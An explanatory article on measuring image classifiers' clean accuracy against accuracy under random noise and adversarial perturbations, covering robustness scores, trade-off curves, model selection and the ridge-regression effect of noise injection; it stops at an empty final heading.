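# Clean test accuracy as a measure of correctness, and its trade-off with robustness when training injects noise

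## Correctness and robustness as two properties of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example a photograph to "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's weights, and the numbers the units pass on are its activations. Developers train a network on many examples, each with a label that gives the correct category. They adjust the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are far from the labels. Then they measure how often the trained network is right on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training.

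Much of the research uses the same few photo datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes of equal size, and 10,000 of the images are reserved for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

Correctness means giving the right answer, and robustness means still giving it when the input is disturbed. A model can do well on a clean test and still fail when the same photographs are slightly grainy. Another model can give steady answers however the pictures are altered, even if most of those answers are wrong.

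### Random and worst-case disturbances

A perturbation is a change to a classifier's inputs, weights or activations that does not change the correct answer. Some perturbations happen by chance, through a faulty sensor or a measurement error. Experimenters usually imitate these with Gaussian noise. For every pixel, they draw a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and add it to the pixel's value. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, is the noise level. To interpret a σ of 0.1, a reader needs to know whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and whether the noise is added in training or in testing. Salt-and-pepper noise, another common choice, turns a randomly chosen share of the pixels fully black or white.

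Adversarial perturbations are deliberate. An algorithm searches, within a stated size limit, for the change that does the most damage. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing for adversarial perturbations, which checks whether any harmful perturbation exists, from testing for random ones, which estimates how likely the prediction is to stay correct.

An input's robustness to random perturbations can differ from its robustness to adversarial attack. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) explain why by picturing inputs as points on a plane and the classifier's decision boundary as a line where its answer changes. One point lies very close to the line, but only a few directions lead across it. Another lies farther away, but the line curves around it so that many directions lead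 across. A random push can be equally likely to change the answer at both points, while an attacker needs a much smaller push at the point near the line. On two small datasets, ranking inputs by distance to the nearest adversarial example gave a partly different order from ranking them by the chance that a random perturbation changes the answer.

Developers can prepare a model for either kind of disturbance. Noise injection adds fresh random noise to the inputs, weights or activations at each training step. Adversarial training uses inputs altered, within a stated limit, to raise the model's loss as much as possible. A standard model is trained with neither. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate yet brittle and adversarial training as robust yet conservative, which is a fair first approximation.

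### Definitions

The most useful formal definitions come from Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. Let D be the distribution of future inputs, h(x) the model's answer for an input x, and c(x) the true label. Correctness is the probability that the two agree:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this, because the future inputs are not available. Testers therefore estimate it with m test examples x₁ … xₘ and their labels y₁ … yₘ:

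Ê(h) = (1/m) · Σ I(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ),

where I is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The survey's name for this estimate is empirical correctness. On undisturbed test inputs it is the model's *clean accuracy*. The estimate carries sampling error: with 10,000 examples and a clean accuracy of 93%, the standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so a gap of a few tenths between two models may be luck.

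Robustness builds on correctness. If S is the system and δ(S) the same system under perturbation, then

r = E(S) − E(δ(S)).

In practice, testers replace the second term with *perturbed accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly after a stated disturbance. This is called *noisy accuracy* if the disturbance is random noise of a stated strength, and *adversarial accuracy* if it is the most damaging disturbance that an attack finds within its limit. The estimate of r is then the *accuracy drop*, which is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, so a robust system has a small r.

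Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) revised the scheme in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*. They reserve correctness for performance on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and use generalization for performance on a slightly different distribution and robustness for performance under small perturbations of the inputs. They separate the three because the properties do not always improve together, so a test set that suits one may be wrong for another. None of the 30 software-engineering papers they examined had checked whether its method improved generalization.

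### Why one number misleads

A program that answers "cat" to every image in CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 10%, because one test image in ten is a cat. Noise cannot change its answer, so its perturbed accuracy is also 10% and r = 0, the same score a perfectly robust system would get, even though the program is useless. The robustness measure that Scher and Trügler propose would also give it a perfect score, because they count how often a prediction changes, whether or not it was right to begin with. Their measure captures only stability, which is sensible for their purpose, since an insurer who has turned a customer down may want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

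A model cannot lose more accuracy than it has, so r can never exceed clean accuracy, and weak models tend to look robust. The constant program is an extreme case. The same effect appears in *Noise Injection* (2025), which tested models trained with and without noise on data from a familiar distribution and on data from a shifted one. In one run, the gap between the two accuracies narrowed from 0.250 to 0.240 with noise, but accuracy fell on both kinds of data, from 0.944 to 0.928 on the familiar and from 0.694 to 0.688 on the shifted.

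Perturbed accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier's errors come from learning the task poorly or from sensitivity to noise. Suppose two models each classify 60% of noisy images correctly, but one has a clean accuracy of 62% and the other 95%. The first never learned the task well, and noise barely lowers its accuracy. The second learned the task but loses more than a third of its correct answers to noise. Better training data might help the first model, while noise injection might help the second.

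Accuracy with and without a disturbance does not show how many individual answers the disturbance changes. Let b be the share of inputs that go from right to wrong under the disturbance, and g the share that go from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is b − g, so a drop of 5 points could mean that 5% of inputs became wrong and none became right, or that 12% became wrong and 7% became right. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the result for each input. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies how attacks move an input step by step towards a wrong answer. It restricts that part of its analysis to 3,000 test inputs per model that the model classified correctly before the attack, because inputs that were wrong from the start would distort the statistics. Adversarial accuracy alone can also reveal little about clean accuracy. In the same study, a model trained only on clean data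 got 0 of 10,000 inputs right under attack at both attack limits tested, a score compatible with almost any clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy also matters because many of the inputs a classifier receives in use are undisturbed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against attacks, recommends always reporting it. The guide argues that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much if attacks are very rare and mistakes under attack have minor consequences. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), such a loss can bring an organization more misclassifications, a worse experience for users and possibly less revenue. The size of the loss depends on the model chosen as reference.

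### Where clean accuracy falls short of correctness

Clean accuracy estimates correctness on the distribution the test set came from. Zhang, Harman and colleagues point out that test data usually don't fully represent future data. For example, high accuracy on clear daytime photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on photographs taken at night. More test data from the same source would not fix this.

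Wrong labels also make test accuracy a less reliable measure of correctness. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, or a sample of them in the largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, with 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and about 5.8% for ImageNet. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models tested, but larger networks had gained an undeserved advantage by reproducing the systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50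 if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, a higher rate than earlier work had estimated. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, although the original labels allow only one answer. Under the new labels, the accuracy of EVA-02, the best specialist image model, stayed at about 91%, while that of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The gap between the two models narrowed partly because the labels were corrected and partly because the new scoring is more lenient and accepts any valid label.

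Label errors do not reliably cancel when one subtracts perturbed from clean accuracy. If a model correctly classifies a mislabelled image, its answer counts as wrong. If noise then makes the model misclassify the image, the new answer usually counts as wrong too, so the difference in accuracy does not include this failure. ImageNet-C, a popular set of corrupted images, reuses ImageNet's validation images and labels, so it has the same label errors. Label errors are also more common among the images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult cases, have a wrong label. Much of a very accurate model's remaining measured error may therefore come from wrong labels.

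Clean data already contain noise. Light arrives in discrete packets, which gives photographs a grain known as shot noise, one of the corruptions listed in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) notes that heat and poor lighting add electronic noise in digital cameras and that JPEG compression discards detail. The tests themselves add more damage. The images in ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. "Clean" therefore means that the experimenter added no noise, and a picture at σ = 0 still contains an unknown amount.

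### The four-cell experiment

Measuring the effect of noise in training requires at least two models, one trained with noise and one without, with everything else kept the same. Both models are then tested on clean and on noisy data. This design is old enough that public data sets exist for it. KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets*, a collection of tables for classification, include versions with noise in the training part, the test part or both, and the original tables provide the case without added noise.

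Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, provide a clear example with CIFAR-10. Their noise was salt-and-pepper, strong enough to overwrite one pixel in five. They corrupted a chosen share of the training images, a close relative of injecting fresh noise at each step, and trained ten networks for each setting. With noise in 10 to 20% of the training images, the approximate averages were these:

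| | Tested on clean images | Tested on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 93% | 25% |
| Trained with some noisy images | 91% | 91% |

The top row shows that noise lowers the standard model's accuracy by 68 points. The bottom row shows that the drop is close to zero for the model trained with noise. The left column shows that training with noise lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points, and the right column shows that it raises accuracy under noise by about 66 points. The diagonal from 93% to 91% does not isolate the effect of either the training or the test, because both change along it.

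The reduction in the accuracy drop equals the gain in perturbed accuracy plus the loss in clean accuracy (here, 68 = 66 + 2). A loss on clean data therefore lowers r just as a gain on noisy data does, and only the separate columns show how much each contributed. In the example above, nearly all of the reduction came from the gain in perturbed accuracy. In another run in *Noise Injection*, about two thirds of the reduction came from worse performance on familiar data. That run measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Noise cut the gap between familiar and shifted data from 0.233 to 0.077, but the score on familiar data fell from 0.895 to 0.790.

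Training with noise does not always reduce clean accuracy. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with one noisy pass through the data for every five clean ones. With Gaussian noise, the error on clean images fell from 25.7% to 24.9%, and the average error on corrupted images fell from 52.6% to 47.5%. The clean gain is small, about twice its margin of uncertainty. The corrupted images included blur and weather effects as well as noise, so the error on them also reflects disturbances that were absent from training.

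Four cells describe one noise level. If the experimenter holds the test noise fixed and repeats the training at several noise levels, the pairs of clean and perturbed accuracy form a *trade-off curve*. The curve shows how much clean accuracy the classifier loses for each further gain in perturbed accuracy.

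## Scores that combine clean and perturbed accuracy

Each pair of accuracies on a trade-off curve is computed from the results on every test input. The table gives these results for an invented classifier, tested once on clean images and once on the same images with random noise added.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 78% | 16% | 94% |
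| Wrong on the clean image | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Clean accuracy is 94% and noisy accuracy is 80%, a drop of 14 points. But noise changed the correctness of 18% of the predictions, making 16% wrong and 2% right. These shares can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone. Since only 6% of the predictions were wrong without noise, the share that noise corrected could be anywhere from 0% to 6%, and the total share that changed could be anywhere from 14% to 26%.

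The table also gives a better estimate of sampling error. If b is the spoiled share, g the repaired share and n the number of images, the standard error of the drop is √((b + g − (b − g)²)/n). With 10,000 images, that is 0.40 points. Treating the two tests as using separate sets of images would give 0.47 points.

This table does not show whether noise replaced one wrong answer with another among the 4% of images that the classifier got wrong both times. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, therefore includes a second score, the flip probability, which counts every change of answer. The network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time in sequences where a picture gradually changed size.

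Random noise can correct an error because it pushes an input in a direction unrelated to the label. If a photograph of a cat lies just on the "dog" side of the decision boundary, some pushes will move it back. When a model makes more errors, noise has more chances to correct one. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 combinations of corruption and strength. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean pictures and about half a point more, on average, with corrupted ones. The researchers infer that the model hardly uses the pictures, but the gain amounts to only two or three of the 532 questions, so it could also be due to luck.

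### Natural error, boundary error and astuteness

An ideal attack can leave an input unchanged, so any input the model already gets wrong stays wrong. Adversarial accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. If it does in a test, the attack was probably faulty.

This gives a simple identity, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use as the basis of their analysis:

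adversarial error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. A model with 94% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy has an adversarial error of 50%, of which 6% is natural error and 44% is boundary error. Boundary error equals the accuracy drop under a perfect attack. A real attack misses some vulnerable inputs, so it underestimates boundary error. Under random noise, total error equals natural error plus the spoiled share minus the repaired share (in the table, 20 = 6 + 16 − 2).

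Two classifiers can split their adversarial error between natural error and boundary error very differently. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line, divided into stripes that alternate between positive and negative labels. Each stripe is as wide as the largest perturbation the attacker can make. The best possible classifier for clean inputs has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and adversarial error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a lower adversarial error of 50%, all of it natural error. The example is artificial because moving a point into the next stripe changes its true label, which perturbations normally don't do. The training method TRADES weighs natural error against boundary error.

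Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, count only predictions that are both stable and correct. For a classifier f and an input x, they define the robustness radius ρ(f, x) as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. *Astuteness* at radius r is then

Ast(f, r) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y],

where y is the true label. Apart from inputs that lie exactly at the limit, this equals one minus the adversarial error. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, explain the need for the concept with a constant classifier. The program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image, for example, has an astuteness of only 10%.

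Astuteness is hard to measure. Adversarial accuracy gives only an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the one tested failed. A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change smaller than r alters the answer.

A classifier can have high clean accuracy but low astuteness. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose that 5% of all labels, in both training and test data, are wrong at random. With very many training examples, the predicted label matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. But almost every input then has a mislabelled training example extremely close to it. Wang and colleagues prove that in this situation the robustness radius and astuteness both shrink towards zero as the training data grow.

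For random noise, the counterpart of astuteness is the 78% in the first cell of the table, the share of images the model gets right both with and without noise. Noisy accuracy is 2 points higher because it also counts images the model gets right only with noise. Even 78% is a high estimate, because it comes from one draw of noise per image. Requiring the model to be right on nine more noisy versions of each image could only lower the share or leave it unchanged.

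### Summary scores and the rankings they produce

Researchers who compare many models usually want one number for each. In an invented example, Model A correctly classifies 90% of clean images and 72% of noisy ones, and Model B 70% and 54%. Some scores also use a reference model, which here has 60% clean accuracy and 40% noisy accuracy. Effective robustness also uses the trend among standard models, which here typically reach 74% under noise if they match A's clean accuracy and 50% if they match B's.

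| Score | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 16 points | B |
| Relative drop | 20% | 23% | A |
| Corruption error | 47% | 77% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 90% | 80% | B |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +4 points | B |

Model A is more accurate than Model B on both clean and noisy images, so no user who cares about correct answers should prefer B. Yet Model B ranks first on three of the five scores.

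**Accuracy drop** is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, so it doesn't show how accurate a model was to begin with. This is useful for studying the effect of noise alone, but here it leaves out A's 20-point lead on clean images.

**Relative drop.** *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions about images, divides the drop by clean accuracy, which gives 1 − perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy. It separately counts answers that change from right to wrong. Dividing corrects for a model with low clean accuracy having less accuracy to lose, and here it ranks A first. The score can still favour the worse model. A classifier with 80% clean and 72% noisy accuracy has a relative drop of 10%, while one with 95% and 80% has a relative drop of 16% despite being better on both. Experimenters who test many noise levels can extend the ratio to an area under the whole accuracy curve.

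Relative drop also doesn't account for guessing. With ten equally common classes, a model that falls from 20% to 10% accuracy is doing no better than guessing, but its relative drop is only 50%. Saxena and colleagues deal with this by also giving each model the same questions without the pictures. They divide the drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which is the accuracy with clean pictures minus the accuracy with none. A score of 100% means that corruption has removed the whole benefit of seeing the picture.

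On MMMU-Pro, this score ranks some models differently than plain error rates do. InternVL3.5-8B scored 41.0% with clean pictures and lost 16.5% of its visual gain on average, while Molmo2-8B scored 31.2% and lost 1.0%. Molmo2-8B therefore looks far more robust by this score, although InternVL3.5-8B made fewer errors on corrupted pictures.

**Mean corruption error.** Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average over them would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by comparing each model with AlexNet, an older image network. For each corruption c, they add up the model's error rates E(s, c) over five levels of severity s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

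CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. With a single corruption, mCE ranks models exactly as perturbed accuracy does, so a model's score can improve just because the model becomes more accurate on all images, including clean ones.

The relative version removes that advantage by subtracting the clean error rate from every term, above and below the line:

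Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet, clean].

Its average, the relative mCE, can rank real models in the opposite order from mCE. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. The published error rates imply an average accuracy on corrupted images of about 21% for AlexNet and 39% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 thus loses about 37 points to corruption and AlexNet about 35, although ResNet-50 classifies almost twice as many corrupted images correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement on corrupted images and that robustness itself had barely changed. That is a fair reading, but ResNet-50 is still the better choice of the two networks.

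A low relative mCE can likewise accompany many errors on clean images. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) tested a brain-inspired classifier on handwritten digits, training it and the comparison models only on clean images. Its relative mCE was 34.1%, against 99.9% for ResNet-18, but it misclassified 11.7% of the clean digits, which Zhang acknowledges as a trade-off of the method. The relative score alone does not show which model classifies more of the corrupted digits correctly.

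Mean corruption error (mCE) is more informative when clean accuracies are high. On Tamil handwritten characters, *uTHCD-C* (2026) reports mCE values from 0.75 for the ConvNeXt network to 1.85 for MnasNet, where the reference model scores 1. MnasNet's clean accuracy was above 97%, which did not indicate how badly it would do on corrupted characters.

The choice of reference model affects the score because it determines how much each corruption counts. Brightness changes raise AlexNet's error by only 13 points, while impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, raises it by 49. In the relative score, an extra point of error under brightness changes therefore counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model will do, which is true for putting corruptions on a common scale but not for ranking models. Suppose one model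 has error rates of 20% in fog and 60% under noise, and another has 30% and 45%. If the reference model's error rates are 40% and 80%, the first model has the lower mCE (62.5% against 65.6%). If they are 60% and 60%, the second model does (62.5% against 66.7%).

The reference model varies between benchmarks. *uTHCD-C* uses VGG16-BN, and Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which adapts the scores to forecasting, uses a simple seasonal forecast. mCE values from different benchmarks therefore cannot be compared directly.

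Averages also hide rare but severe failures. On MMBench, a dataset whose questions depend more on the pictures, Qwen3-VL-30B lost 3.5% of its visual gain on average, or less than 2 points of accuracy. Its worst drop among the 133 settings was 29.4 points. A developer whose software applies that distortion to every picture would learn little from the average.

**Effective robustness.** Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better on disturbed data too, without any special training. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, set out to separate this general advantage from robustness proper. They fitted a curve β to the results of 78 standard ImageNet models, which gives the accuracy on shifted data that a standard model with clean accuracy x would be expected to have. A model's effective robustness is the amount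 by which it beats that expectation:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the curve fitted the standard models almost perfectly. The score shows whether a training method improves robustness more than an ordinary gain in accuracy would. But the score depends on the models used to fit the curve, and each kind of disturbance needs its own curve, so one fitted for new photographs cannot be used for Gaussian noise.

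A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls on both clean and shifted data. Lower clean accuracy reduces the shifted accuracy expected of the model, and effective robustness rises if actual shifted accuracy falls by less than the expected accuracy does. Taori and colleagues found this pattern in a video test that scored each model on its worst frame among the neighbours of a chosen frame. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above their expected accuracy, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the same network without adversarial training.

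Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method causes, and say that a useful method should score above zero on both measures. For noise injection, relative robustness is the gain in accuracy on noisy inputs over the standard model.

### Choosing between models

Someone choosing a model can first discard any candidate if another is at least as good on both clean and perturbed accuracy and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto front*. In the invented comparison above, A beats B in this way, so B can be discarded without calculating a score.

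*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) provides five real candidates, all versions of ResNet-18. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other four were trained with the paper's method for withstanding corruption, each using a different measure of similarity.

| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 32.9% | no |
| SVCCA | 69.6% | 33.2% | yes |
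| CKA | 68.6% | 34.8% | yes |
| l₁ norm | 67.4% | 36.8% | yes |
| l₂ norm | 67.3% | 36.4% | no |

SVCCA beats ordinary training on both clean and perturbed accuracy, and the l₁ norm beats the l₂ norm. Some of these margins are only a few tenths of a point, so another training run might change which versions are on the Pareto front.

The front leaves three candidates without a rule for choosing among them. One option is to set a minimum clean accuracy and take the model with the best perturbed accuracy above it. This is easy to apply, but a small change in the minimum can change the choice, since 68% selects CKA and 69% selects SVCCA. The developer also needs to justify the minimum.

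A developer who can estimate how often disturbed inputs will occur can calculate expected accuracy instead. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, do this for adversarial attacks, and the formula works equally well for random noise. If a share q of inputs is noisy, a model with clean accuracy C and noisy accuracy N has an expected accuracy of

(1 − q) · C + q · N.

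Let the standard model have accuracies C₁ and N₁, and the noise-trained model C₂ and N₂. The two are equally good when

(1 − q)(C₁ − C₂) = q(N₂ − N₁).

The left side is the clean loss, weighted by how often inputs are clean, and the right side is the noisy gain, weighted by how often they are noisy. Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q = clean loss / (clean loss + noisy gain).

If a standard model has 95% clean and 60% noisy accuracy, and a noise-trained model has 90% and 80%, noise training loses 5 points on clean inputs and gains 20 on noisy ones. The models have the same expected accuracy, 88%, when the share of noisy inputs is q = 5/(5 + 20) = 0.20. If one input in ten is noisy, the standard model leads by 91.5% to 89%. If half are noisy, the noise-trained model leads by 85% to 77.5%.

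The denominator is how much training with noise shrinks the accuracy drop (from 35 to 10 points in this example), so the break-even share is the fraction of that reduction that comes from lower clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, that fraction is 2/68, so training with noise gives higher overall accuracy once about 3% of inputs are noisy. If a noise-trained model is also better on clean data, there is no break-even share, because it is more accurate at every mix of clean and noisy inputs.

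By the same arithmetic, SVCCA has the highest expected accuracy in *Suppress and Diversify* when corrupted images make up less than about 38% of the total, and the l₁ norm has the highest when they make up more. CKA is never the best of the three, because it lies just below the straight line that joins the other two on a plot of the two accuracies, although *Suppress and Diversify* adopts it for its main experiments as the better balance. Near the crossover it falls short by only about a hundredth of a point, which is too little to matter in practice. Still, a model can be on the Pareto front, as CKA is here, without having the highest expected accuracy at any mix. A developer would choose such a model to meet a minimum clean accuracy, or because a middle option limits the possible regret when the mix is unknown.

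Samsinger and colleagues used published CIFAR-10 results to calculate a break-even share of about 17% for adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. They note that an attacker may control as little as 1% of the inputs in practice. At that share, a developer might reasonably leave the model undefended, even if the attacker attacks every input they control.

That conclusion assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on a disturbed input costs k times as much as one on a clean input, the noisy gain counts k times and the break-even share becomes

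q = clean loss / (clean loss + k · noisy gain).

With k = 10, the break-even share for the models at 95/60 and 90/80 falls from 20% to 2.4%. The better model for a spam filter could therefore differ from the better model for a car's camera, even if the accuracies and the share of disturbed inputs were the same for both uses.

Sampling error matters most when the loss in clean accuracy is small. With 10,000 test images, chance alone could double a measured loss of half a percentage point or reduce it to zero, and the break-even share would change almost in proportion.

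Real inputs also vary in how much noise they contain. Dong and colleagues use the operational profile, a concept from software engineering that gives the probability of each possible input occurring in use. The chance of error on the next input is an average over this profile, and the formula with q is the simplest case, in which inputs are either clean or have a single level of noise. A developer who knows how often each noise level occurs can weight the accuracy at each level accordingly. mCE, by contrast, gives every type of corruption the same weight, however rare it is in use. However, the profile has to be estimated from data collected in operation, and Dong and colleagues expect this to require very large samples for images, which have thousands of pixels.

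## How injected noise changes what a model learns

Training with injected noise minimises the average loss over many noisy versions of each example, and the weights that minimise this average are usually not the best for clean inputs. For simple models, a short calculation gives the exact effect of the noise. It also shows why clean accuracy can first rise along a trade-off curve, then fall below its starting value as the noise increases.

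### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a category. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results, so the prediction for input xᵢ is w·xᵢ. Ordinary training finds the weights that minimize the squared error summed over the n training examples, Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², where yᵢ is the target value for xᵢ.

Now add noise εᵢ to each input, independently for every feature, with mean zero and variance σ². The squared error on example i becomes

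(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² − 2(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(w·εᵢ) + (w·εᵢ)².

Over many draws of noise, the middle term averages to zero. In the last term, each feature contributes its squared weight times σ², and the products of different features average to zero. That leaves σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Over all n examples,

expected noisy error = Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + nσ²‖w‖².

Minimising this sum is *ridge regression*, a standard method that adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the weights small, with λ = nσ² here. The equivalence is exact at every noise level, and the noise need not be Gaussian. But it depends on averaging over many draws of the noise, so training on a single noisy copy of the data gives only an approximation.

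LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of course materials, gives the solution of ridge regression in closed form. With λ = nσ² it is

ŵ = (XᵀX + nσ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs with one row per example, y the list of labels and I the identity matrix. The formula shrinks some weights much more than others. Suppose the data have an average squared value of d along one of their principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of features. Noise multiplies the weight in that direction by d/(d + σ²). At σ² = 0.25, a direction with d = 1 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with d = 0.01 keeps less than 4%.

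### Why a little noise can help on clean inputs

Weights estimated from a limited number of examples are never quite right, because the labels contain random errors. Kakade's *Ridge Regression; Dimensionality Reduction; and Feature Selection* splits the resulting error into two parts. The variance measures how much the predictions would differ if the random errors in the labels had been different. The squared bias measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. If the true relationship is linear, ordinary regression has no bias, and all its excess error is variance. Ridge regression adds some bias to reduce the variance.

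An invented example shows how the exchange works out. Let the features be uncorrelated with an average squared value of 1, so that XᵀX = nI, and let the true weights have ‖w‖² = 1. Let the variance of the ordinary estimates, summed over all the weights, be v = 0.25. This happens, for instance, with 25 features, 100 examples and label errors of variance 1. The ridge formula then divides every weight by 1 + σ². The variance falls to v/(1 + σ²)², and the squared bias rises from zero to σ⁴/(1 + σ²)². Together,

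clean excess error = (σ⁴ + v)/(1 + σ²)².

"Excess" means the squared error beyond the random part of the labels, which no model can predict. Noise of variance t in the test inputs adds t(1 + v)/(1 + σ²)² to this error. The table gives the excess error for clean inputs and for noisy inputs with t = 1.

| Variance of training noise (σ²) | Excess error on clean inputs | Excess error on noisy inputs |
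|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Up to σ² = 0.25, more training noise lowers both the clean error and the noisy error. Between 0.25 and 1.5, it lowers the noisy error but raises the clean error, so the two trade off only in this range. At σ² = 2/3, the clean error is the same as without training noise, while the noisy error is less than half as large. Above 1.5, more noise raises both errors.

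In this example, clean error is lowest when the training noise has variance σ² = v, and it exceeds its no-noise value once σ² is above 2v/(1 − v). Noise therefore helps less when there is more data. With four times as many examples, v falls to 0.0625, and the best noise level reduces the clean error by 6% instead of 20%. The previous optimum, σ² = 0.25, now raises the clean error from 0.0625 to 0.08.

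These are squared errors, and clean accuracy does not necessarily change with them. If a model chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, shrinking every weight by the same factor changes none of its answers. Noise affects a classifier's answers when it shrinks some weights more than others, which happens when the features differ in spread.

Dhifallah and Lu found a similar pattern for a classifier in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021). They analysed a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights F, so training sets only the output weights w. They added Gaussian noise to several copies of each input. As the number of copies grows, training on them becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) and an extra penalty of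 ½wᵀRw. The matrix R is the sum of an ordinary ridge term and a multiple of FᵀF, so the penalty is heavier on some combinations of weights than on others.

The proof relies on a conjecture that the network's outputs behave like Gaussian variables when the network has very many inputs and units. Simulations with a few hundred input features agreed closely with the predictions. For the activation functions tested, the error on clean test inputs had a single minimum as the noise level rose, as in the invented example.

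The same analysis shows how noise interferes with memorising. Without noise, the test error peaks when the network has about one random feature per training example, just enough to fit every label. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, the network has ℓ times as many points to fit, and the peak moves to about ℓ features per original example. Smaller networks then have a lower test error than they would without noise.

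### Smooth networks

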